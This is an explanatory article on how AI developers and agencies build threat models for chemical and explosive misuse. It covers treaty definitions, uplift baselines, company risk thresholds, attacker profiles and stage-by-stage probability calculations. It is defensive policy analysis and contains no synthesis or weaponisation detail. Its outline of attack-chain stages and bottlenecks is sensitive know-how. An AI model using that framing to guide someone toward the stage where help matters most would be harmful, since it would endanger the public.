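# Threat models for chemical and explosives misuse of AI: precursors, synthesis routes and weaponisation as categories of analysis

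## What a chemical or explosives threat model is

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a particular harm, through which stages, and where a safeguard could stop them. For chemicals and explosives, the harm is a deliberate poisoning or blast, and the account runs from the first intention to the injury. AI developers took the method from cybersecurity and national security work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

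A developer builds a threat model to find out which help from an AI system would matter, to whom, and what the system should therefore refuse. The subject of a request is rarely enough to decide this. Explaining why certain chemicals are poisonous gives someone what a textbook would, but a question that looks more mundane could matter far more if the answer removed the obstacle that would otherwise stop most attackers.

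*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a threat model into four parts: the actors who might misuse an AI model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's abilities to each task, and the harm itself. NIST recommends that developers identify these before training starts. It also notes that a single ability can belong to several threat profiles, since a criminal organisation and a state would use it differently.

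The part of threat modelling specific to AI is matching a model's abilities to the tasks needed to cause harm. Harm to the public usually requires a whole chain of tasks, as NIST points out, and a model may help with only a few of them. Controls on physical materials may affect the outcome more than anything a chatbot writes. The matching therefore often shows that a worrying ability changes little, because the hard part of the chain lies elsewhere. It can also show that an ability that seems minor matters a lot, because it helps with the hard part.

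Some analysts start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, while others start with something a model can do and ask how a person might abuse it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Either way, the result is mostly qualitative. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the past failure rates of components, but analysts of AI misuse have few cases to count and rely on expert judgement. They also have to consider that, unlike a faulty component, a person blocked by a safeguard at one stage may try another.

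Chemical and explosives threat models sort the attacker's problems into three categories, each of which is really a kind of question.

- **Precursors.** A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make a toxic agent or an explosive, usually with lawful uses of its own. The analyst asks what a person would have to obtain, and who might notice.
- **Synthesis routes.** A synthesis route is a sequence of chemical steps from starting materials to a product. Here the question is whether an AI system makes a workable sequence easier to find or to carry out.
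- **Weaponisation.** Weaponisation is the stage between having a harmful material and having a usable weapon. The analyst asks how much still stands between a person who has the material and the harm that person intends.

### Intent makes the weapon

Analysts of chemical threats can start from the legal definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements. Article II counts three things as chemical weapons, "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors; munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm through the toxic properties of those chemicals; and equipment specifically designed for direct use with such munitions. An empty munition of this kind is therefore a chemical weapon even if the chemical is stored elsewhere.

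The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Read literally, this covers much of what a hospital pharmacy stocks. The treaty also defines "precursor" broadly, as any reactant that takes part at any stage of production, not only the starting material.

The Convention treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for purposes it does not prohibit and the types and quantities fit those purposes. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, keeps ordinary industry outside the definition. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including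 domestic riot control.

Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on what it is meant for. A drum of a toxic industrial chemical is ordinary stock in a factory that needs it, but if someone buys the same drum to poison people, it is a chemical weapon even before anyone opens it. Purpose also matters when governments use riot control agents, which police may use at home but armies may not use as a method of warfare.

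As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, the Convention does not define "chemical weapons purposes". It lists the purposes it allows and bans all others. The treaty's schedules name chemicals for declaration and inspection, but they do not limit the definition of a chemical weapon, so a toxic chemical invented next year will fall under it without an amendment.

Inspectors cannot observe intent directly, so they compare the type and quantity of a chemical with its stated purpose. An AI developer usually has much less evidence, often just a conversation and some account details. A filter based only on a list of forbidden names would miss dangerous chemicals that are not on the list, and it would obstruct toxicologists, emergency planners and historians who have good reason to discuss the ones that are.

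The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, runs into this difficulty when it proposes signs of misuse. One sign is a design request that involves highly toxic structures "without legitimate purpose". Software can check whether a structure is highly toxic, but developers will find it hard to judge whether the purpose is legitimate, which is the same test as the general purpose criterion.

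Explosives mostly fall outside this law. An explosive may give off poisonous fumes, but people use it for its blast. The European non-proliferation course at nonproliferation-elearning.eu makes the same distinction, noting that other weapons may have poisonous effects but toxicity is the intended effect only in a chemical weapon. The idea behind the general purpose criterion still applies to explosives, because a quarry operator and a bomber can want the same material.

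### Dual use, tacit knowledge and uplift

A kitchen knife is dual use because nearly everyone who buys one wants to cook, but a few people have used one to kill. In arms control, the term covers chemicals and equipment that have peaceful uses but can also help make weapons. In AI, it also covers abilities. Software that predicts toxicity lets a drug company drop a bad candidate early, but a malicious user can use the same predictions to identify dangerous molecules. The developer cannot remove the harmful use and keep the beneficial one, because both depend on the same knowledge. Every refusal therefore also denies help to lawful users, and a threat model should show that the refusal reduces the risk of misuse.

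Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A bread recipe gives the weights and times, but a first loaf can still fail because the baker has not yet learned how the dough should feel. Chemistry involves a great deal of tacit knowledge. The OPCW working group describes it as experience in troubleshooting, optimisation and scale-up, and counts it among the historical barriers to illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. The other barriers were access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains.

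The working group thinks AI may weaken this barrier. Planning software now makes some choices that once depended on a chemist's experience, and automated laboratories can work with less human handling. But much of the group's evidence comes from reviews of lawful research, and the group itself says automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research settings. This evidence supports claims about where the technology is heading better than claims about what an untrained person in a poorly equipped room can do today. Even when a written answer describes what an expert would look for, the reader may fail to see it.

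Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability beyond what other available tools would allow. For example, a man who can complete his tax return correctly in a weekend with a search engine and the official guidance gets no uplift from a chatbot that also takes him a weekend, however fluent its explanations. The same chatbot gives large uplift to someone who would otherwise have given up. Its text is equally good in both cases, so the quality of the text alone is not enough to determine uplift.

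Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They define uplift as how much a model increases a non-specialist's ability to plan or execute high-consequence misuse, compared with public tools alone. On their account, an evaluator must show that the model can produce harmful text, and must also specify whose ability is being tested, what those people could look up anyway, which kind of attack the test covers, how graders will score the results, and how big a difference counts.

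The choice of baseline affects measured uplift more than it seems to. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with search engines, open literature and community forums. NIST tells developers to count existing AI models among the alternatives as well. Suppose a company releases a model about as good as a strong one already in wide use. Accurate evaluations could find that the new model gives substantial uplift over a search engine but almost none over the existing model.

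The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open problem. If every developer measures only the risk its new model adds beyond existing models, each increase can look acceptable while the total risk climbs, which the Forum calls "risk creep". A baseline fixed at some past date avoids that, but it may hold back a careful company while less careful rivals carry on. A baseline that moves with each release is right for measuring what one release changes, but it is a poor guide to how much overall risk has grown. If a threat model reports uplift without naming its baseline, readers can't tell which of the two is being measured.

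### Why the three kinds of harm scale differently

Policy documents usually group these weapons together as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) or, with explosives added, CBRNE. Both the Forum's list of risk domains and the study by Gupta and colleagues use CBRN. The grouping is useful for organising a government department, but it is a misleading guide to how much damage follows from a given amount of help.

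Unlike chemicals and explosives, some pathogens spread from person to person after release. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection alone produces 1,024 new cases for every original one, without further action by the attacker. Real outbreaks are less regular because people fall ill at different speeds, some become immune, and health authorities step in. A chemical does not copy itself, and its effect on the people it reaches weakens as it thins out or breaks down. An explosion is over almost at once and loses force with distance.

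An attacker who wants to do more harm with chemicals or explosives generally needs more material, more exposed people or more attacks. Each adds work, and more material also means more to buy, make, store and move, which gives suppliers and police more chances to notice. With a contagious disease, a small quantity could in principle be enough. This is one reason to expect controls on physical goods to do more against chemical and explosive threats than against contagious ones.

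Some biological agents are not contagious, so dividing threats into chemical and biological does not neatly separate contagious threats from the rest. In its example scenarios, NIST distinguishes a transmissible agent that could start an epidemic from a release over a populated area, and it puts known chemicals and non-transmissible biological agents together in the second group. Grouping threats by mechanism of harm in this way is more useful for comparing consequences than using the CBRN categories.

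Chemical and explosive harms are serious despite their lower ceiling, and they can be immediate. An epidemic may leave weeks to trace contacts and treat people, but a blast leaves no such time, so safeguards against it have to work before the event.

### Who builds these models

AI companies do much of the threat modelling, since they decide what their systems will answer. They do their own research, commission outside studies, and hold workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* aims to develop a shared understanding of threat models for biology. Companies have a conflict of interest because they decide which threats are serious enough to block and also have a product to sell.

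Few AI developers employ many weapons specialists, so they bring some in. Gupta and colleagues, for example, included Amazon staff and researchers from Nemesys Insights, and the weapons specialists helped set the criteria as co-authors. Academic groups and independent researchers also contribute.

Government institutes can add information that companies cannot easily get about actual attackers and past plots, some of it secret. NIST therefore proposes that government bodies supply suitable threat profiles and that developers test whether a model's abilities change them. Britain's AI Security Institute also studies the security risks of advanced AI for the British government.

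The OPCW approaches the problem through the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its working group had 15 members from science, academia and industry and met through 2025. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the group acknowledges, so it cannot order a developer to change a model, but it can explain the Convention to developers and advise states on what misuse might look like. The group recommended that the OPCW list warning signs for national authorities and track the companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis.

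A developer knows its model well but may know little about the people who would abuse it, while officials may be unable to share what they know. NIST allows for this in its advice on documentation, under which a developer may show sensitive details only to the appropriate national security authorities.

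## Which actors and harms the models cover

Any threat model starts by choosing what kind of attacker to consider, how much harm counts, and which tools the attacker would have without the AI system. These choices determine much of the result before any testing. For example, a chatbot that explains undergraduate chemistry helps a beginner a great deal but a professor hardly at all, so two teams could test the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is dangerous because they assumed different attackers.

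A threat model describes an actor's money and whether they work in a group, as well as their skill. Someone with money can pay for equipment and help, and a group can divide the work and carry on when one member gives up. The level of harm determines which events the model covers. Counting every poisoning would make an ordinary library seem dangerous, while counting only disasters that kill millions would exclude most plausible chemical attacks.

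AI companies use their safety policies to publish their choices about which actors and harms to cover, in the form of thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with such policies, nine of which set thresholds. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to do so.

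### Anthropic's two thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has one threshold for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and deploy it.

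CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities that wants to develop a new kind of weapon. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets the team do without that specialist all the way from designing the agent to deploying it. Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

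For CB-1, Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections, which include classifiers (separate models that block requests or answers in a prohibited category) and controls on who may be exempt from them. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses, and it intends to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to harm.

### Whether a chemical weapon could reach CB-2

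In a footnote, Anthropic says that CB-2 particularly concerns weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Anthropic does not explain how this comparison applies to chemical weapons.

Unlike the virus, a chemical does not spread from person to person. To kill millions, a chemical attacker would need industrial-scale production and a long series of successful attacks. It is hard to imagine a team with a few million dollars managing this. A chemical weapon, however novel, is therefore very unlikely to reach CB-2 if deaths are the measure. In practice the threshold is mostly about biology, although its title includes the word "chemical".

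This reading could be wrong. "Consequences" might include economic and political damage, which can affect far more people than an attack injures. The phrase "in particular" may also allow for lesser catastrophes.

If the reading is right, though, the two thresholds leave a gap. Suppose a well-funded team of chemists used a model to design a new toxic chemical that could kill several thousand people. CB-1 would not cover this case because it deals with known weapons and people with basic training, and CB-2 would not because the harm falls far short of a pandemic. Anthropic could still block the team's requests, since its usage policy covers harms that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not. But the public would learn nothing about this danger from a finding that a model is below CB-2.

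Meta once openly made a similar division. Its framework, as METR compiled it in December 2025, put known "medium-impact" biological and chemical weapons together in the lowest group of outcomes, and the two more serious groups covered only biological weapons. Meta has since replaced that framework, so it is evidence of how one company ranked the two kinds of weapon, not of its current policy.

### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

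OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help.

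OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A very large chemical attack could meet that definition, but it is less clear whether one could reach the Critical level. OpenAI's example of a Critical threat is one comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it refers to millions of deaths. The laboratory-equipment route to Critical mentions only biology. Chemistry's place at the top level is therefore about as uncertain at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

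OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but it gives priority to biological tests because, it says, biological threats could be more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a reasonable way to use limited testing resources if models' abilities in biology and chemistry rise together. If a model became unusually good at chemistry without a matching gain in biology, OpenAI's indicators could miss it.

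The definition of High also doesn't specify what share of novices a model would have to enable. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a group of 10,000, that is either one person or everyone. Both would involve "meaningful" help to somebody, but the risks to the public are very different.

OpenAI is replacing this framework, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026. The company was still using the existing thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

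Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets a single critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

In April 2026 Google added a lower level, for models that create a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". Many chemical attacks would plausibly fit that description better than the severe one, though Google does not say that it had chemicals in mind. It set no such level for cyberattacks or manipulation. Models at both levels need an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and those at the critical level also need a safety case, a structured argument that the risk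 is acceptable.

| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon or harm | Baseline in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with a basic technical background | Known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel weapons, in particular those with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
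| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working with laboratory equipment | Highly dangerous novel threats; for the model working alone, biological threats | None given |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Severe harm from any of the four kinds of weapon | No generative AI |
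| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Significant but not severe harm from any of the four | No generative AI |

None of the three companies has a threshold for chemistry alone. Anthropic and OpenAI each combine it with biology, and Google also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these thresholds covers explosives.

The table also shows that OpenAI describes a novice who lacks knowledge, while Google describes an actor who lacks resources. An unemployed chemist with a PhD and no savings would fit only Google's description, and a millionaire with one year of university chemistry would fit only OpenAI's. The two companies may therefore be preparing for somewhat different people, even though both are usually said to worry about unsophisticated attackers.

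All the stated baselines are fixed in the past, which avoids the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. A 2021 baseline counts all the help that chatbots have provided since then, while a 2023 baseline treats the help from early chatbots as already available.

Google later returns to a moving comparison when it decides whether it can release a model that has reached one of these levels, because it considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be true of a single release, but it means one company's weak safeguards can make another's release look more acceptable.

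### What the companies have concluded about their models

OpenAI has treated its most capable models as High in biology and chemistry since July 2025, as a precaution. The label requires the company to have strong safeguards in place before release. OpenAI can apply it without first proving that a model helps novices as much as the label implies. The label therefore reflects a decision about safeguards and does not prove that novices can now make chemical weapons with a chatbot. It is even weaker evidence about chemistry because biological tests serve as indicators for the whole category.

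In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1 but not CB-2. This means Anthropic thinks the model could significantly help people with basic training acquire and use known weapons, but could not replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would need for a new one.

Both halves of that conclusion may mislead about chemicals. CB-1 applies to chemical "and/or" biological weapons, so a model can reach it through its biological ability alone. If the COVID-19 comparison all but excludes chemicals from CB-2, a model may fall short of CB-2 and still be very useful to a team designing a new toxic chemical. Only tests of chemical ability could settle either point.

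Anthropic has also changed the wording of its higher threshold, which makes findings hard to compare over time. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability. By April the policy's example of an attacker was a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, and the current test is whether a model can replace a scarce specialist.

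Anthropic says it made the May change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for the new version, since it specifies the obstacle that the model would have to remove, while "substantially help a state program" is vague. But the company moved away from the old test after finding that it could no longer clearly pass it, which gives sceptics a reason to question the change. The September result doesn't settle the doubt about state programmes, because it concerns a different question.

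### Describing an attacker more fully

Zhang compared how twelve companies describe the attackers in their policies. A few companies are specific. The AI company Magic, for instance, describes a cyberattacker who has three months, a million dollars' worth of computing and a talented undergraduate's knowledge of computer science. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and some, including Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, do not describe an attacker.

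Zhang argues that testers should specify the attacker before they begin, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Otherwise two laboratories can appear to measure the same risk while starting from different assumptions. The paper proposes six attributes for the purpose:

- **Technical sophistication:** how well the attacker can use AI models, from typing prompts to altering the model itself.
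- **Prior domain knowledge:** what the attacker already knows about, say, chemistry.
- **Organisational capacity:** how many people are involved and how they divide the work. The tiers run from a lone actor or tiny cluster to an institution with more than a hundred members.
- **Operational infrastructure:** the premises, equipment and computers already at the attacker's disposal.
- **Financial capacity:** from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
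- **Time horizon:** from less than a day to more than six months.

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five. Separating AI skill from subject knowledge is especially useful for chemistry, because an experienced chemist may be clumsy with a chatbot and a gifted programmer may never have worked in a laboratory. Both could be called "moderately skilled", but they need different help, and a safeguard that stops one may not stop the other.

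The attributes also show how much the companies leave unspecified. In CB-1, Anthropic mentions the attacker's education and allows for groups, but gives no budget or deadline. A tester who gives participants an afternoon and another who gives them six months could both claim to be testing for CB-1, and might well reach opposite conclusions.

Zhang designed the scheme mainly for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a wrong assumption about attackers by closing accounts or tightening a filter. An open-weight developer cannot recall the copies, so its assumptions have to be right before release. Yet Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published descriptions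 of the attackers they have in mind.

The scheme is convincing as a checklist, because an empty row shows what a tester forgot to decide, but it has less support so far as a measuring instrument. Its tiers come from earlier research on terrorism, skill and cybersecurity, and nobody yet knows whether, for example, the step from $50,000 to $60,000 changes what an attacker can do with an AI model. The scheme also allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, more than any company could test, so analysts would still have to choose which attackers matter most.

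### Lone novices, groups and states

Companies' threat models mostly focus on novices. The thresholds that their AI models have reached, or that they treat as reached, concern people with little training, and they often imagine the user as one person with a chatbot. This focus arguably neglects the attackers most able to succeed. Zhang reports that terrorism researchers have linked an organisation's size and connections to how deadly it is. A group can assign the chemistry to one member and the money to another, and it can learn from a failure that would make a lone attacker give up.

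The companies focus on people with little expertise because they have the most to gain from a good explanation and because there are far more of them. Google expects actors with low to medium resources to get the most uplift. Anthropic said in 2025 that its threat model for people with basic training involves large numbers of users gaining access to a model without safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak than through an employee stealing the model.

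Whether a threat model should focus on novices or trained groups depends on how many of each would attempt an attack, how much AI raises their chance of success, and how many people each attack would harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 novices would attempt an attack and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Successful attacks then rise from one to five on average. Suppose also that ten trained groups would attempt one and that AI raises their chance from 30% to 40%, which raises successful attacks from three to four. The novices account for more of the extra attacks, but if an attack by a group harms ten times as many people, the groups account for more of the extra harm. Nobody has good figures for any of these quantities, so the choice between novices and groups remains a matter of judgement.

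The companies do account for groups, so the objection is too strong if it means otherwise. CB-1 mentions groups, CB-2 is about a team, and OpenAI's Critical level is about experts. According to Zhang, Meta's April 2026 policy covers actors from small cells of low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources. The narrower problem is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover trained people mainly when they work on something new. A competent chemist who wants help with a known weapon therefore fits neither threshold, because the lower one is for less skilled people and the higher one is for new work.

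Microsoft's policy, as compiled by METR, includes a threshold for this person. Its Medium level applies when a model increases the ability of someone with a relevant PhD to develop a known threat. Its High level covers experts with novel threats and moderately skilled people with known ones. Covering these combinations of skill and novelty leaves fewer gaps than setting only two thresholds, one for low-skilled people with known threats and one for experts with novel ones, though Microsoft treats the Medium level as only a moderate concern.

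The missing case, a small organised group with one trained member, probably matters more for chemicals than for contagious diseases. This is also an inference, based on the extra material and work that a larger chemical attack requires, which a group with more people and money could more easily supply. A threat model built around one untrained person may therefore suit biology better than chemistry, where such a group could be the more serious attacker.

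Refusing requests will not achieve much against states. A government with its own weapons chemists gains little from a chatbot's explanations of known chemicals, and if it wants an AI model for more advanced work, it may be able to steal one or use an open-weight model. Protection against states therefore depends more on how well the developer guards the model's weights. How much security a developer recommends depends partly on which attackers it has in mind. Google recommends moderate security for models at its critical level, because it doubts that the actors who would gain most from such a model could mount a serious theft. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at level 4 of a scale by the research organisation RAND, two levels above Google's starting point, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations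 on its own.

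## How the chain of stages works and how uplift is calculated

Once analysts have decided which attackers to consider, they work out what those attackers would have to do. They usually write this down as a threat chain, an ordered list of the stages between choosing an aim and causing harm. Gupta and colleagues use one chain for both chemical and biological weapons:

- **Domain selection:** choosing the kind of weapon, such as chemical or biological.
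- **Agent selection:** choosing the harmful material.
- **Target selection:** choosing whom or what to attack.
- **Resource acquisition:** getting the materials, equipment and people that later stages need.
- **Production:** making the harmful material.
- **Weaponisation:** turning the material into part of a usable weapon.
- **Deployment:** getting the weapon to the target and using it.
- **Personal protection and circumvention of defences:** staying unharmed and not being stopped.

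The stages do not strictly follow the listed order. Personal protection is listed last, but an attacker would also need it during production and deployment. The choice of stages depends on the weapon and on what the analyst wants to know. Gupta and colleagues have no weaponisation stage in their radiological chain, and their nuclear chain includes crossing a border. They left out the attacker's escape, which matters a great deal to police but may not change the number of casualties.

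Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide the chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, recommend splitting a stage until an expert can estimate the chance of passing it. They warn against going further, because a very detailed chain describes one path and misses others that an expert would include in a broader estimate. They also leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and avoid counting the same failure at two stages.

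### Shanghai AI Laboratory's scheme

A list of stages omits the attacker. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes the attacker in a three-part scheme of environment, threat source and capability.

In its chapter on biological and chemical risks, "environment" means the attacker's skills and facilities, divided into four groups ranging from novices working at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. "Threat source" means the attacker's aim, which may be to obtain a known agent more easily, make an existing one more harmful or develop a new one. "Capability" means what the AI model can help with, across six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification.

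These labels are confusing because most readers would expect a threat source to be a person. The scheme is based on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whose website does use the term that way, giving "external malicious actors" as the threat source for misuse.

The two chains don't match stage for stage. Shanghai AI Lab's "build" seems to cover both making an agent and preparing it for use, which Gupta and colleagues separate into production and weaponisation. Shanghai AI Lab's "amplification" means increasing the effect of an attack, which Gupta and colleagues mention as an optional extra. Gupta and colleagues' chain is more useful for chemicals, because a single "build" stage doesn't distinguish having a toxic chemical from having a usable weapon, and because Shanghai AI Lab wrote its stages with biology in mind.

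The Shanghai scheme is better at showing what an analyst has left out. Four groups and three aims give 12 combinations, each with six stages, so a complete analysis would cover 72 questions about where an AI model helps. Shanghai AI Lab didn't attempt such an analysis. It used automated tests as a substitute for measuring what people could do with a model's help, and said it would need detailed threat modelling before making stronger claims about biological and chemical risks. The next version of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five kinds of risk, but not biological or chemical ones.

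### Multiplying the chances

If an attacker must pass every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance of passing stage 2 for someone who has already passed stage 1, and so on. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by P. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this number by the average harm per successful attack to get the expected harm. It adds up the results for different kinds of attack, and counts the difference between the totals with and without AI as the harm due to AI.

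Gupta and colleagues told their expert graders to estimate the chance of success at each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded. Otherwise a hopeless production plan would also lower the score for deployment, and multiplying the two scores would count the same failure twice.

Suppose an attack has four stages, A to D, and the chances of passing them are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the letters do not refer to particular stages in the lists above. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.005, so on average one attempt in 200 would succeed.

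Suppose an AI system raises the chance of success at A from 0.5 to 0.9. The overall chance rises from 0.005 to 0.009, which is less than double, though someone testing only A would be alarmed because attackers who used to fail half the time now rarely fail. If the system instead doubles the chance at C, from 0.1 to 0.2, the overall chance rises to 0.010, even though attackers still fail at C four times out of five. The increase at C is only 10 percentage points, compared with 40 at A, but it has a larger effect because the overall chance depends on how many times larger each stage's chance becomes, which is 2 for C and 1.8 for A.

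Help at a single stage can raise that stage's chance of success to at most 1. If the other stages stay the same, this multiplies the overall chance of success by at most one divided by that stage's baseline chance.

| Stage | Baseline chance | Overall chance if AI made this stage certain | Largest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.010 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.025 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.050 | 10 |
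| D | 0.5 | 0.010 | 2 |

The bottleneck argument is that help matters most at the stages where attackers usually fail. But even perfect help at C would leave 95% of attempts failing, because attackers would have to get through A, B and D as before.

The argument also means that testers who count only gains of at least ten percentage points can miss larger effects. Raising the chance of success at one stage from 2% to 8% quadruples the overall chance but falls below that threshold. Raising it from 80% to 90% meets the threshold but increases the overall chance by only an eighth.

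The table shows how much the chance of success at each stage could rise, but an AI system may not be able to produce all of that improvement. A chatbot could help attackers who fail at a stage because they don't understand something, but it may not help those stopped by a locked door. The bottleneck that matters for uplift is therefore the stage where AI can produce the largest proportional gain, which is not always the stage with the lowest chance of success.

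Bottlenecks can also be defined by the resources they take. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work on cyberattacks Murray and colleagues describe, count any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck. Some steps are slow and expensive but nearly always work. Help with such a step barely changes the chance that a given attempt succeeds, but the attacker could use the time and money saved on another attempt. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to combine, and regard the two approaches as complementary.

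### Where the simple calculation fails

The formula is exact if each number is the chance of success for people who have reached that stage. But analysts often have only an average for all attackers, and people who pass one stage tend to be better than average at the next. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this correlation.

The error can be large. Suppose a chain has two stages, and half the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at both stages, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, and nearly all of the attackers who succeed are skilled.

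If an AI system raises the unskilled attackers' chance of passing the first stage to 90% but doesn't help them at the second, the share of all attackers who succeed rises only from 41% to 45%, because most of the extra people who pass the first stage fail the second. The average chance of passing the first stage rises from 50% to 90%, so an estimate based on that average would wrongly predict 80% more successful attacks.

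Averages can also hide a large effect. Suppose instead that half the attackers pass the first stage 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Only 9% succeed. If AI made the first stage certain for everyone, 50% would succeed, more than five times as many. The average chance of passing that stage was 50%, so the limit in the table would have been a twofold increase. The limit holds for each kind of attacker separately, but it can fail for a mixed group. Calculating the result for each kind of attacker before combining them is therefore safer, which is another reason to describe attackers precisely before testing.

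In the simple calculation, the attacker also gets only one try at each stage. With a 10% chance at C and three independent tries, the chance of passing at least once is 27%, which raises the overall chance in the four-stage example from 0.5% to about 1.4%. This leaves less room for AI to help, because perfect help at C could multiply the overall chance by only 3.7 rather than 10. But real tries are rarely independent. Someone who failed because of a misunderstanding will probably fail again unless they find out what went wrong, and each new try takes time and may attract attention. An AI system that helped a person learn from a failure could matter more than one that slightly improved the first try.

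An attacker may also have several ways to pass a stage. If they can try two independent methods, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Blocking one method lowers this to 10%. If choosing one method rules out the other, Murray and colleagues count only the chosen method's chance of success.

An AI system may help at several stages, and the effects multiply. If it makes the chance of success at each stage in the four-stage example 1.5 times as large, the overall chance becomes about five times as large. A team that tested each stage separately might find only modest uplift at each one and conclude that the risk was low. Bad advice reduces the overall chance. An answer that raised A to 0.9 but contained a hidden mistake that halved C would give the attacker an overall chance of 0.0045, slightly lower than with no help.

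AI may also change how many people try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' paper, separates three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is an increase in an attack's chance of success, volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims. If AI doubles the chance of success and triples the number of attempts, the number of successful attacks will be six times as high.

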